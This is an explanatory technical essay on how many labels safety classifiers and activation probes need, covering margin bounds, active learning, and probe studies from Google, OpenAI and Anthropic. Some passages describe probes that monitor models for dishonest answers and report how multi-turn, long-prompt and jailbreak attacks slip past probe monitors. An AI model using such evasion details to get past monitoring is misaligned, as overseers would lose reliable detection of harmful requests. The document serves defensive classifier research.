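| A direction in 4,096 dimensions, and an offset | 4,097 | 82,000 | 1,640,000 |

The middle row might describe a policy that combines a few concepts the model already represents, such as harm, chemistry and level of detail. The last row's figures allow for the worst possible arrangement of the activations, in which fifty labels would be too few to train a probe. Fifty may be enough when restricted and permitted examples lie far apart, because many directions then separate them and the probe needs to find only one.

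The width of the gap, called the margin γ, is the distance from the separating plane to the nearest example. Let R be the length of the longest activation vector. The ratio R/γ is small when the gap is wide compared with the spread of the data.

The classic mistake bound is for the perceptron, an algorithm from 1958 that starts with all its weights at zero and goes through the examples one by one. It adds a misclassified example's activations to the weights if the example is restricted and subtracts them if it is permitted. Albert Novikoff proved in 1962 that the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, as *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (2013) recounts. For the proof, let u be a direction of length 1 that separates the examples with margin γ, ignoring the offset.

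- Each correction raises w·u by at least γ, so after M mistakes w·u is at least Mγ.
- Each correction adds at most R² to the squared length of w, because it happens only when w points the wrong way for that example. After M mistakes, the length of w is at most R√M.
- Since w·u can't exceed the length of w, Mγ ≤ R√M, and therefore M ≤ (R/γ)².

The limit doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so a probe with 4,096 weights and a probe with a million have the same limit if their margins are equally wide.

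*Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) turns the limit on mistakes into a limit on the error rate on new data, of order (R/γ)²/n. In *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, Larsen and Schalburg (2025) prove a similar limit for every linear classifier with a wide margin, but with an extra logarithmic factor. Reaching 5% error then takes on the order of (R/γ)²/0.05 labels, which is 180 if R/γ is 3 and 2,000 if it is 10. If R/γ is 64, the figure is again 82,000, so the margin no longer helps.

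The margin depends on the policy as well as on the model. Questions about nerve agents probably lie far from questions about gardening in any good model's activations. But under Anthropic's constitution, the detector must also separate data on accessing chemical laboratories from "accessing a college laboratory", and that margin could be very narrow. A wide margin can also come from something irrelevant, such as a difference in writing style between two datasets, so a steep learning curve doesn't by itself prove that the probe has found a harm concept.

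All these formulas give worst-case orders, so they shouldn't be used as forecasts. The bound in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* includes a factor of 24, which would turn the 180 labels above into more than 4,000. Real curves can also fall much faster than the bounds. Viering and Loog explain that the theory allows for the least favourable data at every value of n, whereas a developer faces one fixed stream of traffic. In their example, two equally common groups lie far apart, and a classifier copies the label of the nearest training example. It makes mistakes only if every training example came from the same group, so its average error is 2^(−n), or about 0.1% after ten labels.

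### Choosing which examples to label

A verdict gives more information when it is harder to guess. Each verdict carries one bit if the forum restricts half the posts in a sample, but an average of only 0.08 bits if it restricts 1% of them, because guessing "permitted" is then nearly always right.

Finding a threshold shows how much choosing examples well can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a model has given the forum's posts scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the moderators restrict everything above some unknown score. If they label 100 random posts, neighbouring labelled posts are about 0.01 apart, which locates the threshold to within about 1%. They could instead label the post at 0.5 first. If they permit it, the threshold is higher, and they label the post at 0.75 next. Each label halves the remaining range, so seven labels narrow it to 1/128, which is less than 1%. Locating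 the threshold to within 0.1% takes about 1,000 random labels or ten chosen ones.

Picking examples in this way is called active learning, and the savings aren't always so large. Hanneke (2011) notes in *Activized Learning* that for many simple problems, active learning is no better than random sampling in the worst case. Binary search works on a threshold because the moderators know which end of the scale is restricted. If the restricted posts fall in a small range somewhere in the middle, the moderators will label every post "permitted" until they check one in that range. They can sometimes avoid this by searching for a violation or writing one themselves.

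OpenAI had this problem when it built its 2022 moderation system, because some kinds of violation were extremely rare. Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, they trained a model, used it to score 500,000 samples of real traffic, and chose about 2,000 for people to label. Some of the 2,000 were random, some had high scores, and some had scores close to 0.5, where the model was least certain. About 40% of the chosen samples contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of a random selection. For threatening hate speech, the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%, so 2,000 chosen samples would contain about 13 examples, while 2,000 random ones would probably contain one or none. Models trained on the chosen samples improved more than models trained on random samples in all eight categories.

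Krause and Chang's work at Google used far fewer labels. A language model first classifies ads using only a written description of the violation, such as clickbait. The system groups similar ads within each class and finds where the "clickbait" and "benign" groups overlap. Experts then label pairs of near-identical ads that the model classified differently. The system fine-tunes the model on a random subset of these labels and tests it on the rest, repeating the process until the model stops improving.

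They compared this with fine-tuning on about 100,000 crowd labels. The figures are kappas between the model and the experts.

| Model and task | About 100,000 crowd labels | Curated expert labels | Examples used for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 | About 400 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 | About 250 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 | About 400 |
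| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 | About 250 |

The smaller model gives the clearest measure of the reduction in labels, because its performance hardly changed while the number of examples fell by a factor of 250 to 400. Two experts rated each curated example, so the number of individual ratings fell by about half that factor. The larger model performed better with a few hundred expert labels than with all the crowd labels. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to bigger production models, for which Krause and Chang give no comparable figures.

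The gains can't all be attributed to active selection, because the curated examples also had better labels and a higher share of violations, about 40% against 5% for the crowd-labelled ones. A fair test of selection would have had the same experts label a random sample with the same share of violations. The test sets came from the same curation process as the expert training labels, which probably favoured the models trained on those labels. Results on these test sets are also weak evidence of performance on ordinary ads.

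### Disagreement near the line

One objection to labelling the examples closest to the line is that labellers disagree on them. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) defines an ambiguous example as one that gets different verdicts under a strict and a lenient labelling protocol. If binary search ends at posts on which the moderators' verdicts are close to random, the last few verdicts could send the search the wrong way.

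Asking more moderators about a post makes its label more reliable. If 70% of moderators would restrict the post, a majority vote of 15 matches the majority view 95% of the time. If only 60% would restrict it, the forum needs about 65 votes for the same reliability, and at 55% it needs about 270. Most of the posts in a binary search lie far from the line and need one vote each, so only the last few need many votes. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) gives an example in which binary search with repeated questions still needs exponentially fewer labels than random sampling.

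Giving up on the most disputed posts is also sensible and loses little, because when moderators split 51 to 49, either verdict will displease about half of them. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) presents a method that estimates how much the verdicts on each example vary and avoids asking too many questions about the noisiest ones. Hanneke and Yang proved that, under a standard model of noise, active learning always needs fewer labels than random sampling once the target error is small enough.

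Google's results suggest that the objection is stronger for crowd workers than for experts. The curated ads were chosen because they were confusing, yet the experts agreed with kappas of 0.81 and 0.78, while crowd workers agreed with the experts far less. Krause and Chang say that labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably, although 0.78 was enough on their harder task.

They treat the experts' agreement with each other as a ceiling on the model's performance. The true ceiling may be a little higher. Suppose half the ads are violations and each expert independently gets 5% of them wrong. Two experts then agree on 90.5% of the ads, which is a kappa of 0.81. A perfect detector would agree with either expert on 95%, which is a kappa of 0.90. Its measured error would be 5%, all of it from the expert's mistakes, and more training data would not reduce it. In the learning-curve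 formula, this error is part of c. Testing against the majority verdict of three such experts would reduce this error to about 0.7%.

Whether to spend a labelling budget on more raters or more items depends on the goal. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, simulated comparisons between models using real ratings of toxicity and safety. They found that one to five raters per item were often too few, and that capturing the full range of opinion often took more than ten. When the goal was only to match the majority verdict, as it is for a detector that either flags a post or doesn't, labelling more items helped more than adding raters.

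The ceiling also depends on the test set. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three people judged replies to nine sets of prompts under one written safety policy. Their kappa was 1.0 on ordinary instructions and 0.475 on a set of jailbreaks called Puzzler, where they were unanimous on 64% of the replies.

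## Linear probes trained on few examples

By the margin formula, reaching 5% error takes between 180 and 82,000 labels, depending on how far apart the restricted and permitted examples lie. Researchers have trained probes on anywhere from a single positive example to about 70,000 prompts. The smallest experiments concern spam and dishonesty, while the largest concern weapons and cyberattacks, so the results don't form a single learning curve.

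### One to ten positive examples

When the forum first writes its rule against cheating, its moderators may have three clear violations and thousands of posts that nobody has complained about. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied training sets this lopsided. They were interested in AI systems that misbehave only rarely, and used two stand-in tasks: separating spam from ordinary email using the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, and separating dishonest from honest answers by Llama-3.3-70B.

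For each number of positives (spam emails or dishonest answers), some probes were trained with an equal number of negatives and others with a large fixed set, either 1,750 ordinary emails or 340 honest answers. The table shows how much the large set added, averaged over the five best probe designs.

| Test | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
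| Email spam | 1 to 10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Email spam | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1 to 10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Dishonest answers | 50 to 150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Text-message spam, after training on email | 1 to 10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Text-message spam, after training on email | 50 to 150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

A probe trained on one spam email and one ordinary email can separate them by almost any difference, including length or the sender's signature. Hundreds of ordinary emails vary in these ways, so a probe trained on them stops treating such differences as signs of spam. Fifty spam emails rule out many of the same accidental differences, which is probably why adding more ordinary emails then improves AUROC so little. Ordinary emails are also a poor guide to ordinary text messages, and training on the larger set of ordinary emails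 made spam detection in text messages worse.

The forum could collect 1,750 negatives with little labeling work by assuming that posts nobody reported are fine. If 1% of them do break the rule, about 17 of these labels are wrong, compared with only three known violations. These errors would have little effect under the weighting Tyagi and Heimersheim used for their linear probes, which gives the positives and the negatives equal total weight. With three positives, each one counts as much as 583 negatives, so the 17 mistakes together would weigh about 3% as much as one real violation. A mistake among the three violations would do far more damage because it would corrupt a third of the probe's examples of cheating.

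They also had GPT-4o mini write new spam in imitation of the few real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and the detection rate by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real spam emails. Performance fell when they multiplied the positives by ten or twenty, especially if GPT-4o mini had very few real emails to imitate. Some of the generated emails were very similar to one another, and the probes were probably starting to learn GPT-4o mini's style.

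Tyagi and Heimersheim found that larger models in the Qwen3 family tended to need fewer positives. The trend was clearest with ten positives or fewer, but it was uneven. On text messages, the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes beat the 4-billion-parameter one.

The experiment tested spam and dishonesty, not a harm policy, and it excluded the cases that would make a policy hard to learn. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only the emails that the model classified correctly when prompted directly, and only the questions it could answer correctly. This suited their purpose, which was to detect dishonesty rather than ignorance. The same filter on the forum's data would remove every post where the model's classification of cheating differs from the moderators'. A handful of positive examples can evidently be enough to find a distinction the model already makes, but the experiment can't show how many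 it takes to change that distinction.

### A few dozen labels from real traffic

A developer can also train a probe on synthetic examples first and reserve its labeling effort for real traffic. McKenzie and colleagues did this for "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. This category differs from harmfulness in general, since a patient's question about chest pain is high-stakes but harmless.

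GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, and the probes used activations from layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. With no real training examples, the best probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on six outside datasets, which included medical notes and requests to use software tools. For the four datasets with examples to spare, McKenzie and colleagues continued training the probe on a sample from the same dataset, half of it high-stakes.

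Adding 32 examples improved the average AUROC. With more examples, the probes outperformed the strongest prompted classifier in the study, Llama-3.3-70B answering the question directly. Starting from the synthetic data helped most when there were few real examples, but it still helped when there were 256. Mixing the two kinds of data from the start worked slightly less well than training on the synthetic data first and then on the real examples.

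The 32 labels taught the probe to recognize high-stakes conversations in a new kind of text. GPT-4o labeled both the synthetic and the real examples using the same definition of "high-stakes". If a developer changes the definition, the new labels have to correct part of what the probe has already learned, and that could take many more than 32.

The borderline cases were missing here too. GPT-4o rated the stakes of every example from 1 to 10, and McKenzie and colleagues removed anything between 4 and 7, along with anything GPT-4o was unsure about, from both the training and test sets. This left a wide gap between the two classes, and the theory predicts that few labels are enough when the gap is wide. Even so, before any adaptation, the best probe found only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model.

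The best probe design depended on the amount of data, with a mean-pooled probe doing best on small training sets. An attention probe needed more examples to reach its best performance. It learns a second list of weights that sets how much each token counts, so on this model it has 16,384 weights to fit, twice as many as the mean-pooled probe. Probes needed about as many examples as a fine-tuned Llama model with one billion parameters, and fewer than one with eight billion. This is some direct evidence that probes are label-efficient, although McKenzie and colleagues note that results for the fine-tuned models varied a good deal between runs.

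### Asking a question before probing

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, tested probes on a task closer to applying a company's own policy. They used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled under OpenAI's moderation categories and trained probes for two categories, harassment and violence.

Tillman and Mossing's ordinary probe used GPT-4o's activations at the last token of the passage. In the version they recommend, the developer adds a question after the passage, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and instructs the model to answer yes or no. The probe then uses the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model would answer. They suggest that the question makes the model gather the relevant information from the whole passage at that point. The probe then only needs to find a direction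 that separates likely yeses from likely noes, adjusted wherever the experts' labels differ from the model's answers.

This was generally the most label-efficient method tested, and its lead over the ordinary probe was largest when labels were scarcest. It also performed relatively well when trained on English passages and tested on other languages.

One baseline for the probes was the model's own answer, measured by how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No". This baseline needs no labels and was hard to beat with little training data, but all the main kinds of probe could beat it with enough data. For harassment, "enough" meant at most about 600 positives, because the training data contained no more than that.

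The comparison probably favors the probes. Tillman and Mossing put little effort into wording the question and didn't let the model reason before answering. McKenzie and colleagues chose the best of four prompts for each model, and their probes needed real examples to beat the best prompted classifier. They also point out that their training data differed more from their test data. Tillman and Mossing report anecdotally that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different, larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods.

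The added question also requires more computation, because the guarded model has to process the text again. If the question comes only after the passage, the model can reuse most of that computation for several categories. Tillman and Mossing found that this placement worked almost as well as mentioning the category both before and after the passage.

Adding a question may matter less when labels are plentiful. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 prompts. Their probe with an added question about biological weapons did about as well as their running-average probe, which had no question. The two probes also pool tokens differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the question.

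### Do ready-made features save labels?

If the forum's rule combined five features that the model already computes, the developer would need about 120 clean labels instead of 82,000, according to the theory. A sparse autoencoder seems like a way to find such features. It is a separate network, trained without labels, that expresses each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a very long list. People can interpret many of these features, such as one that responds to mentions of living rooms. The developer picks the features that differ most between restricted and permitted examples and trains a probe on those alone.

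Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to recognising basketball players. They trained on between 2 and 1,024 examples, mostly using Gemma-2-9B. For each task and training size, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first from five ordinary methods and then from the same five plus probes on sparse autoencoder features. Adding these probes made no meaningful difference on average at any training size.

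One likely reason is that choosing the features also takes labels. The study's lists contained between 16,000 and a million features. With ten labelled posts, some irrelevant features will differ between the two groups by chance, and the developer can't tell them from the relevant ones.

Tillman and Mossing had more success with sparse features. On harassment, a probe using only ten of them was competitive when trained on all the available data. But Tillman and Mossing used the full training set to choose those ten from about half a million, so the result is weak evidence about learning from a few labels. They also took each feature's highest value anywhere in the passage, while Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined several tokens, they could match the sparse features with simpler methods on ordinary activations. Better pooling across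 tokens may therefore explain much of the sparse features' apparent advantage.

### Borrowing labels from an existing dataset

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's written reasoning whether its final answer would be harmful. Using the model's own answers as training data requires someone to generate and label them for every new model. As a less laborious alternative, they pasted prompts and replies from an existing safety dataset into a fixed template ending "The above content is" and kept the dataset's labels.

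With mean pooling, probes trained on the templates averaged an AUROC of 0.93 across seven models, compared with 0.95 for probes trained on the models' own answers. When the probes used the highest value of each feature instead, the gap between the two was small for the Llama and Qwen models but exceeded 0.10 for both Gemma models.

These probes are nonlinear, have between 46 million and 86 million parameters, and were trained on whole safety datasets rather than a few examples. The template avoids the need to generate and label answers, but the labels it reuses describe generic harm. A developer with its own policy would still have to relabel the examples where that policy differs from those labels.

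Performance also dropped on prompts from another dataset, Aegis, where AUROC ranged from 0.31 to 0.88. A score of 0.31 is worse than chance, meaning the probe tended to rank harmless cases above harmful ones. The same guard model judged both test sets, so the drop came from a change in the prompts, not the policy. Chrabąszcz and colleagues then kept the probe unchanged and trained a small second classifier on how the probe's score rose and fell during the reasoning. Training this classifier on Aegis data raised AUROC to between 0.85 and 0.93.

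### About three thousand labels for Gemini

Google used surprisingly few examples to train its probes to detect cyberattack requests. Kramár and colleagues list 3,175: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 ordinary requests and 41 attacks spread over several turns. They say they also trained on harmless security questions, which this total doesn't seem to include. Cybersecurity experts wrote or selected the short attack requests and labelled them.

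The table gives error rates for three of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt. The selected probe is nonlinear. It passes each token's activations through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

| Test inputs | Linear probe, mean | Linear probe, running average | Selected probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
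| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on short, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 16.8% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
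| False alarms on very long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

On short requests, about 3,000 labels were enough for the selected probe to miss no more attacks than a prompted Gemini model. The probe also raised fewer false alarms on short security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Those questions are close to the policy line, so this is better evidence that the probe learned the policy than a low error rate on ordinary chat would be. But its false alarm rate on them, 6.7%, is still about ten times the rate for ordinary requests.

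The two linear probes were trained the same way on the same labels and differ only in how they combine tokens afterwards. Changing this pooling step reduced the share of missed attacks in very long prompts from 99% to 2%, but raised false alarms on long harmless prompts from 0.5% to nearly 14%. Thousands more short examples would probably not have fixed either problem. Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe on long prompts, which did well but took 22 times the usual training compute. The selected probe reached similar overall performance without any long training prompts.

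These figures may understate how well linear probes perform. When Kramár and colleagues tested their linear probe on some of the tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues' study, its median AUROC was 0.81, whereas logistic regression, the same kind of classifier, had scored 0.94 in the earlier study. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for larger probes. Poor settings could hurt a probe's performance more than a shortage of labels, and a developer with only fifty labels would have few to spare for checking the settings.

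The random starting point for training affected test error less than the probe's design did. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the probe that did best on validation data. For the median design, this lowered the weighted test error by 0.003 compared with a typical starting point. The gap in error between the best design and the mean-pooled linear probe was about 13 times as large.

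### One label for a whole exchange

Anthropic's probes have used the most labels. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used the same 70,000 or so prompts for every probe they compared, so their results don't show whether the probes needed that many. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later found that their probe stopped improving after about a quarter of their data, but they don't say how many examples that was.

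Their later probe, on Claude Sonnet 4, checks a reply while the model is still writing it, so it needs a score at every token, but each label covers a whole exchange. If a restricted exchange begins with 300 harmless tokens and ends with 20 tokens of weapons instructions, ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving low scores to the harmless opening. If the same opening also appears in a permitted exchange, the two labels conflict, and the probe learns to score the opening at about 0.5.

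Cunningham, Wei and colleagues avoid this by changing how they calculate the penalty for each exchange.

1. For every token t, the probe computes a raw score, z(t) = w·h(t) + b, where h(t) joins the activations from all the model's layers.
2. It averages the raw scores of that token and the 15 before it. Call the result s(t).
3. It computes the usual penalty at each token, L(t), using σ(s(t)) as the score and the exchange's label as the token's label.
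4. It gives each token a weight, v(t) = e^(s(t)) / Σ e^(s(u)), where the sum runs over all the scored tokens u. The weights add up to 1, and high-scoring tokens get most of the total.
5. The penalty for the exchange is Σ v(t)·L(t).

The averaging in step 2 stops a single odd token from flagging an exchange. If one token has a raw score of 8 and the 15 before it each have a score of −4, the average is −3.25, which gives a final score of 0.04.

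Suppose the averaged score s(t) is −4 on each of the 300 harmless tokens and 3 on each of the 20 tokens of instructions. The harmless tokens together then get only 1.3% of the weight.

| Label for the exchange | Penalty with equal weights | Penalty with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 3.77 | 0.10 |
| Permitted | 0.21 | 3.01 |

If the exchange is restricted, the probe has done what the developer wants, and the new penalty is close to zero. With equal weights, the probe would get a large penalty for scoring the harmless opening as harmless. If the exchange is permitted, the high scores at the end are a false alarm that would have cut off the reply. The new weights penalise this mistake heavily, while equal weights would penalise it only slightly because the 300 correct scores would dominate the average.

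In tests on past jailbreak attempts, either change alone reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most. In use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with a running average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

This method lets a developer label whole exchanges, which takes much less work than marking every harmful passage. But each label contains less information, because it doesn't identify which of several hundred tokens made the exchange restricted, so the probe has to learn this during training. Counts of labelled exchanges therefore aren't directly comparable with counts of labelled short posts.

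The labels in the main experiment were scores from a classifier that Anthropic had already fine-tuned on the policy. Yes-or-no labels from the synthetic data pipeline worked about equally well, so the probe didn't need that classifier.

The resulting probe did better against the jailbreaks than the smaller of two fine-tuned classifiers and almost matched the larger one, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses a probe of this type alongside the Haiku classifier. When the probe escalates an exchange, the system computes a final score by weighting the probe's score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%.

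### Why probes stop improving

When a probe stops improving, its error has reached c, the part of the learning-curve error that more labels can't remove. This tends to happen early because training adjusts only the probe's weights and offset, not the activations. Once training has found the best direction in those activations, more labels of the same kind don't improve it. Fine-tuning a classifier can also change its internal features to fit the policy, so additional labels can help it more.

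The number of weights can't be the whole explanation. McKenzie and colleagues list Gemma-3-27B as having 62 layers with 5,376 activations each, so a probe on all its layers would have about 333,000 weights. Many of these are probably redundant. Chrabąszcz and colleagues use only every second layer, because neighbouring layers often contain similar information.

The training data may also run out of variety. Anthropic's examples come from a written policy, and the last three-quarters may mostly repeat the kinds of cases covered in the first quarter. The probe would then stop improving even if it could still learn from new kinds of examples.

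A flat curve also doesn't prove that the probe has learned the policy line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forum tests its probe on 1,000 posts. Of these, 960 are easy and 40 are close to the line, such as questions about game modifications that may or may not give an unfair advantage. A probe that gets every easy post right and guesses on the rest has an accuracy of about 98%. If the new training posts are all easy, accuracy will stay near 98% whether the moderators label 500 or 5,000. The curve will be flat even though the probe has learned nothing about the cases that prompted the moderators to write a detailed rule.

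Anthropic's results show two signs of this problem. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the probe and the Haiku classifier to each refuse 0.1% of everyday chats, and the two stopped nearly the same share of attacks. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, the kind most easily confused with weapons research. Averaging the two detectors' scores also stopped more attacks than either did alone. If both had learned the policy line perfectly, they would have agreed on every exchange, and averaging would not have helped.

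A probe can also score well by relying on particular words. McKenzie and colleagues tested their attention probe on messages they wrote themselves. Despite its high AUROC, the probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and the classification changed when they deleted the word "emergency".

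## Training data generated from a written policy

When a language model writes the training examples from a developer's constitution, as in Anthropic's pipeline, nobody has to judge each one. But the detector learns the language model's interpretation of the rules, which may differ from what the developer meant.

### From a rule to thousands of examples

Anthropic's chemical-weapons constitution lists purifying a Schedule 1 chemical as restricted and the chemistry of water purification as permitted. Sharma and colleagues describe how entries like these become training data, but they leave out some details for security.

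1. A language model writes user messages for each entry. It might ask how to purify a nerve agent for one entry, and how a town makes river water safe to drink for the other. The nerve-agent message counts as restricted and the river-water message as permitted.
2. For every message, the same model writes harmful and harmless replies, which the output classifier needs.
3. A separate prompted model finds refusals among the messages and replies and removes them.
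4. The pipeline rewrites the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) and applying known disguises, alone or in combination. The label stays the same.
5. Anthropic adds a pool of ordinary harmless messages and replies, which it collected from contractors and not from Claude's users.

A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic has trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, writes the data. A safety-trained model would refuse to answer the nerve-agent question and to write many examples for the permitted list, which includes planning a school shooting. The filter would then delete those refusals, and the dataset would lose most of the harmful examples that the policy permits.

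Even helpful-only models sometimes refuse. If a refusal stayed in the training data labeled as harmful, the output classifier would learn to flag sentences like "I can't help with that."

The rewriting step adds labels much faster than it adds information about the policy. In a made-up example, the model writes 100 messages for each of 100 entries, and the pipeline turns each message into seven versions, which gives the developer 70,000 labelled messages. But all 700 versions under one entry have the same label for the same reason, so the dataset reflects only 100 decisions about what to restrict. The variety is still useful because a detector has to apply each decision to slang, French and very long messages. Sharma and colleagues found that adding more kinds of rewriting generally improved detection.

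Rewriting can also make a label wrong. A translation can, for instance, soften a request until it no longer breaks the rule, so the pipeline behind *SingGuard* rechecks every translated example against the policy. For their test set, Sharma and colleagues discarded a rewritten request if its answer overlapped too little with the answer to the original.

### What the permitted examples add

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on subsets of the training data to see how much the classifiers needed. With the false-alarm rate held fixed, detection rose substantially as the subsets grew. The researchers report only the subsets' relative sizes, so another developer can't use the results to decide whether to generate 5,000 examples or five million. The harmful test requests were also all versions of ten chemical-weapons questions, so some of the improvement probably came from recognising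 more disguises rather than from learning which requests the policy prohibits.

Another experiment is more informative about the line between permitted and prohibited content. Sharma and colleagues left out all the data generated from the permitted list but kept the contractors' pool of harmless text. Including the permitted-list data improved robustness by over 40%.

Permitted examples help a classifier catch restricted ones because they let the developer set a lower threshold. Suppose a classifier is trained only on weapons questions and everyday chat. It scores most nerve-agent questions at 0.9, but it scores some chemistry homework at 0.95 because its training included no permitted chemistry. To keep false alarms down, the developer has to set the threshold above 0.95, and most of the nerve-agent questions get through. Training on permitted chemistry might lower the homework scores to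 0.3. The developer can then set the threshold at 0.5 and catch the nerve-agent questions, even though their scores haven't changed.

Sharma and colleagues also removed the permitted list's three groups of topics one at a time: harmless chemistry, harmful topics outside chemistry, and harmless topics outside chemistry. Each removal hurt performance, especially for the output classifier, and no single group mattered most for both classifiers. The harmful topics outside chemistry belong to the disagreement set, so the drop from removing them suggests that a classifier trained without them relies partly on generic harm. But removing harmless topics like gardening also hurt performance, and each removal presumably left less training data, so part of the benefit may come from having more permitted text of any kind.

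Anthropic's early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. An improved system for the same policy cut the false-alarm rate to about 1.74%. The changes included a longer permitted list, more training data, and new thresholds to replace the prototype's deliberately strict ones.

Permitted examples close to the policy's line ought to be the most useful, as long as their labels are right. Anthropic had generated such examples through automated red teaming, in which a language model writes new test attacks along with benign prompts. Sharma and colleagues left this data out of their chemical-weapons classifiers because the "benign" prompts were so similar to restricted content that they made the labels noisier. Near the line, a label becomes wrong if the model departs even slightly from its instructions. However, data from automated red teaming had improved the prototype, so it isn't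 always harmful.

The finished classifiers still wrongly flagged many advanced chemistry questions. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, which is written for graduate students. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so Sharma and colleagues attribute them to the classifiers' limited ability. The permitted list may also contribute, because much of its chemistry concerns household products, cooking and school lessons.

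### Where people still decide

The people who write the rules largely decide which replies a policy allows. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system in which each rule lists what a reply may and may not contain. It gives two sample policies on alcohol for a travel app. One forbids helping minors get beer, and the other, for places where alcohol is illegal, forbids even recommending a bar.

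Baracaldo et al. started with 102 draft policies and asked five colleagues, including legal experts, to debate them. A sixth person with real authority in the company then approved or rejected the results. Merging duplicates accounted for most of the reduction to 80 policies, but the approver also rejected some because the risk didn't need a rule. A language model can suggest rules, but it can't determine which risks a company is willing to accept.

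The generator then has to interpret what people wrote. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that if a developer just asks a model for "unsafe" examples, the results reflect that model's safety training instead of the policy. They don't measure this effect. Their pipeline puts the policy text in the generator's prompt, and a guard model then keeps only the requests it classifies as breaking the policy.

For some topics, the open models had difficulty writing any violations and produced harmless requests instead. An older version of the pipeline, which didn't use the policy, let these through without warning. Labelling them "restricted" would have taught the detector to flag harmless requests. The new version catches this failure, but it also throws away harmless requests that resemble violations, even though such requests are valuable as permitted examples.

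People also correct the detector's mistakes. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues looked for harmless topics that a classifier was blocking, added them to the permitted list, generated new data and retrained, which reduced false alarms. Each correction takes one human judgement, which the pipeline turns into many labels.

False alarms are easier to find than misses because a student whose homework question gets blocked may complain, but a user who gets restricted information won't. A developer therefore has to search for restricted content that the generator has wrongly treated as permitted.

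### When the generator misreads a rule

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random labelling errors, which vary unpredictably from item to item, from systematic errors, which push the labels in a consistent direction. The two kinds of error affect a detector very differently.

Suppose the forum restricts "exploits", by which the moderators mean programs that hack a game. Players also use the word for taking advantage of a bug already in the game, such as a gap in a wall that lets them skip a level. The moderators don't object to posts about these glitches, but the generator applies the rule to them too. Of its 10,000 synthetic posts, 500 are about glitches, and it wrongly labels them all "restricted".

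Suppose another generator applies the rule correctly, but random errors then flip 20% of its labels. This dataset has 2,000 wrong labels, four times as many. The table gives the chance that most labels on glitch posts are wrong, which roughly determines whether a detector learns to flag glitches.

| Glitch posts in the training data | Random errors | Misread rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% |
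| 5 | 5.8% | 100% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 100% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 100% |

Random errors mainly increase the number of labels the developer needs. If a random 20% of labels are wrong, the average label rises from 0 to 0.2 on permitted posts and falls from 1 to 0.8 on restricted posts. The gap between the two groups shrinks from 1 to 0.6, so detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many labels (1/0.6²).

With the misread rule, more data only makes the detector more confident in the mistake. If 3% of the forum's permitted posts are about glitches, misreading this one word will produce a false-alarm rate of about 3%, which is 30 times what automatic blocking tends to allow. The labels made with the misread rule train a worse detector than the randomly flipped labels do, even though they are 95% accurate and the flipped ones are only 80% accurate.

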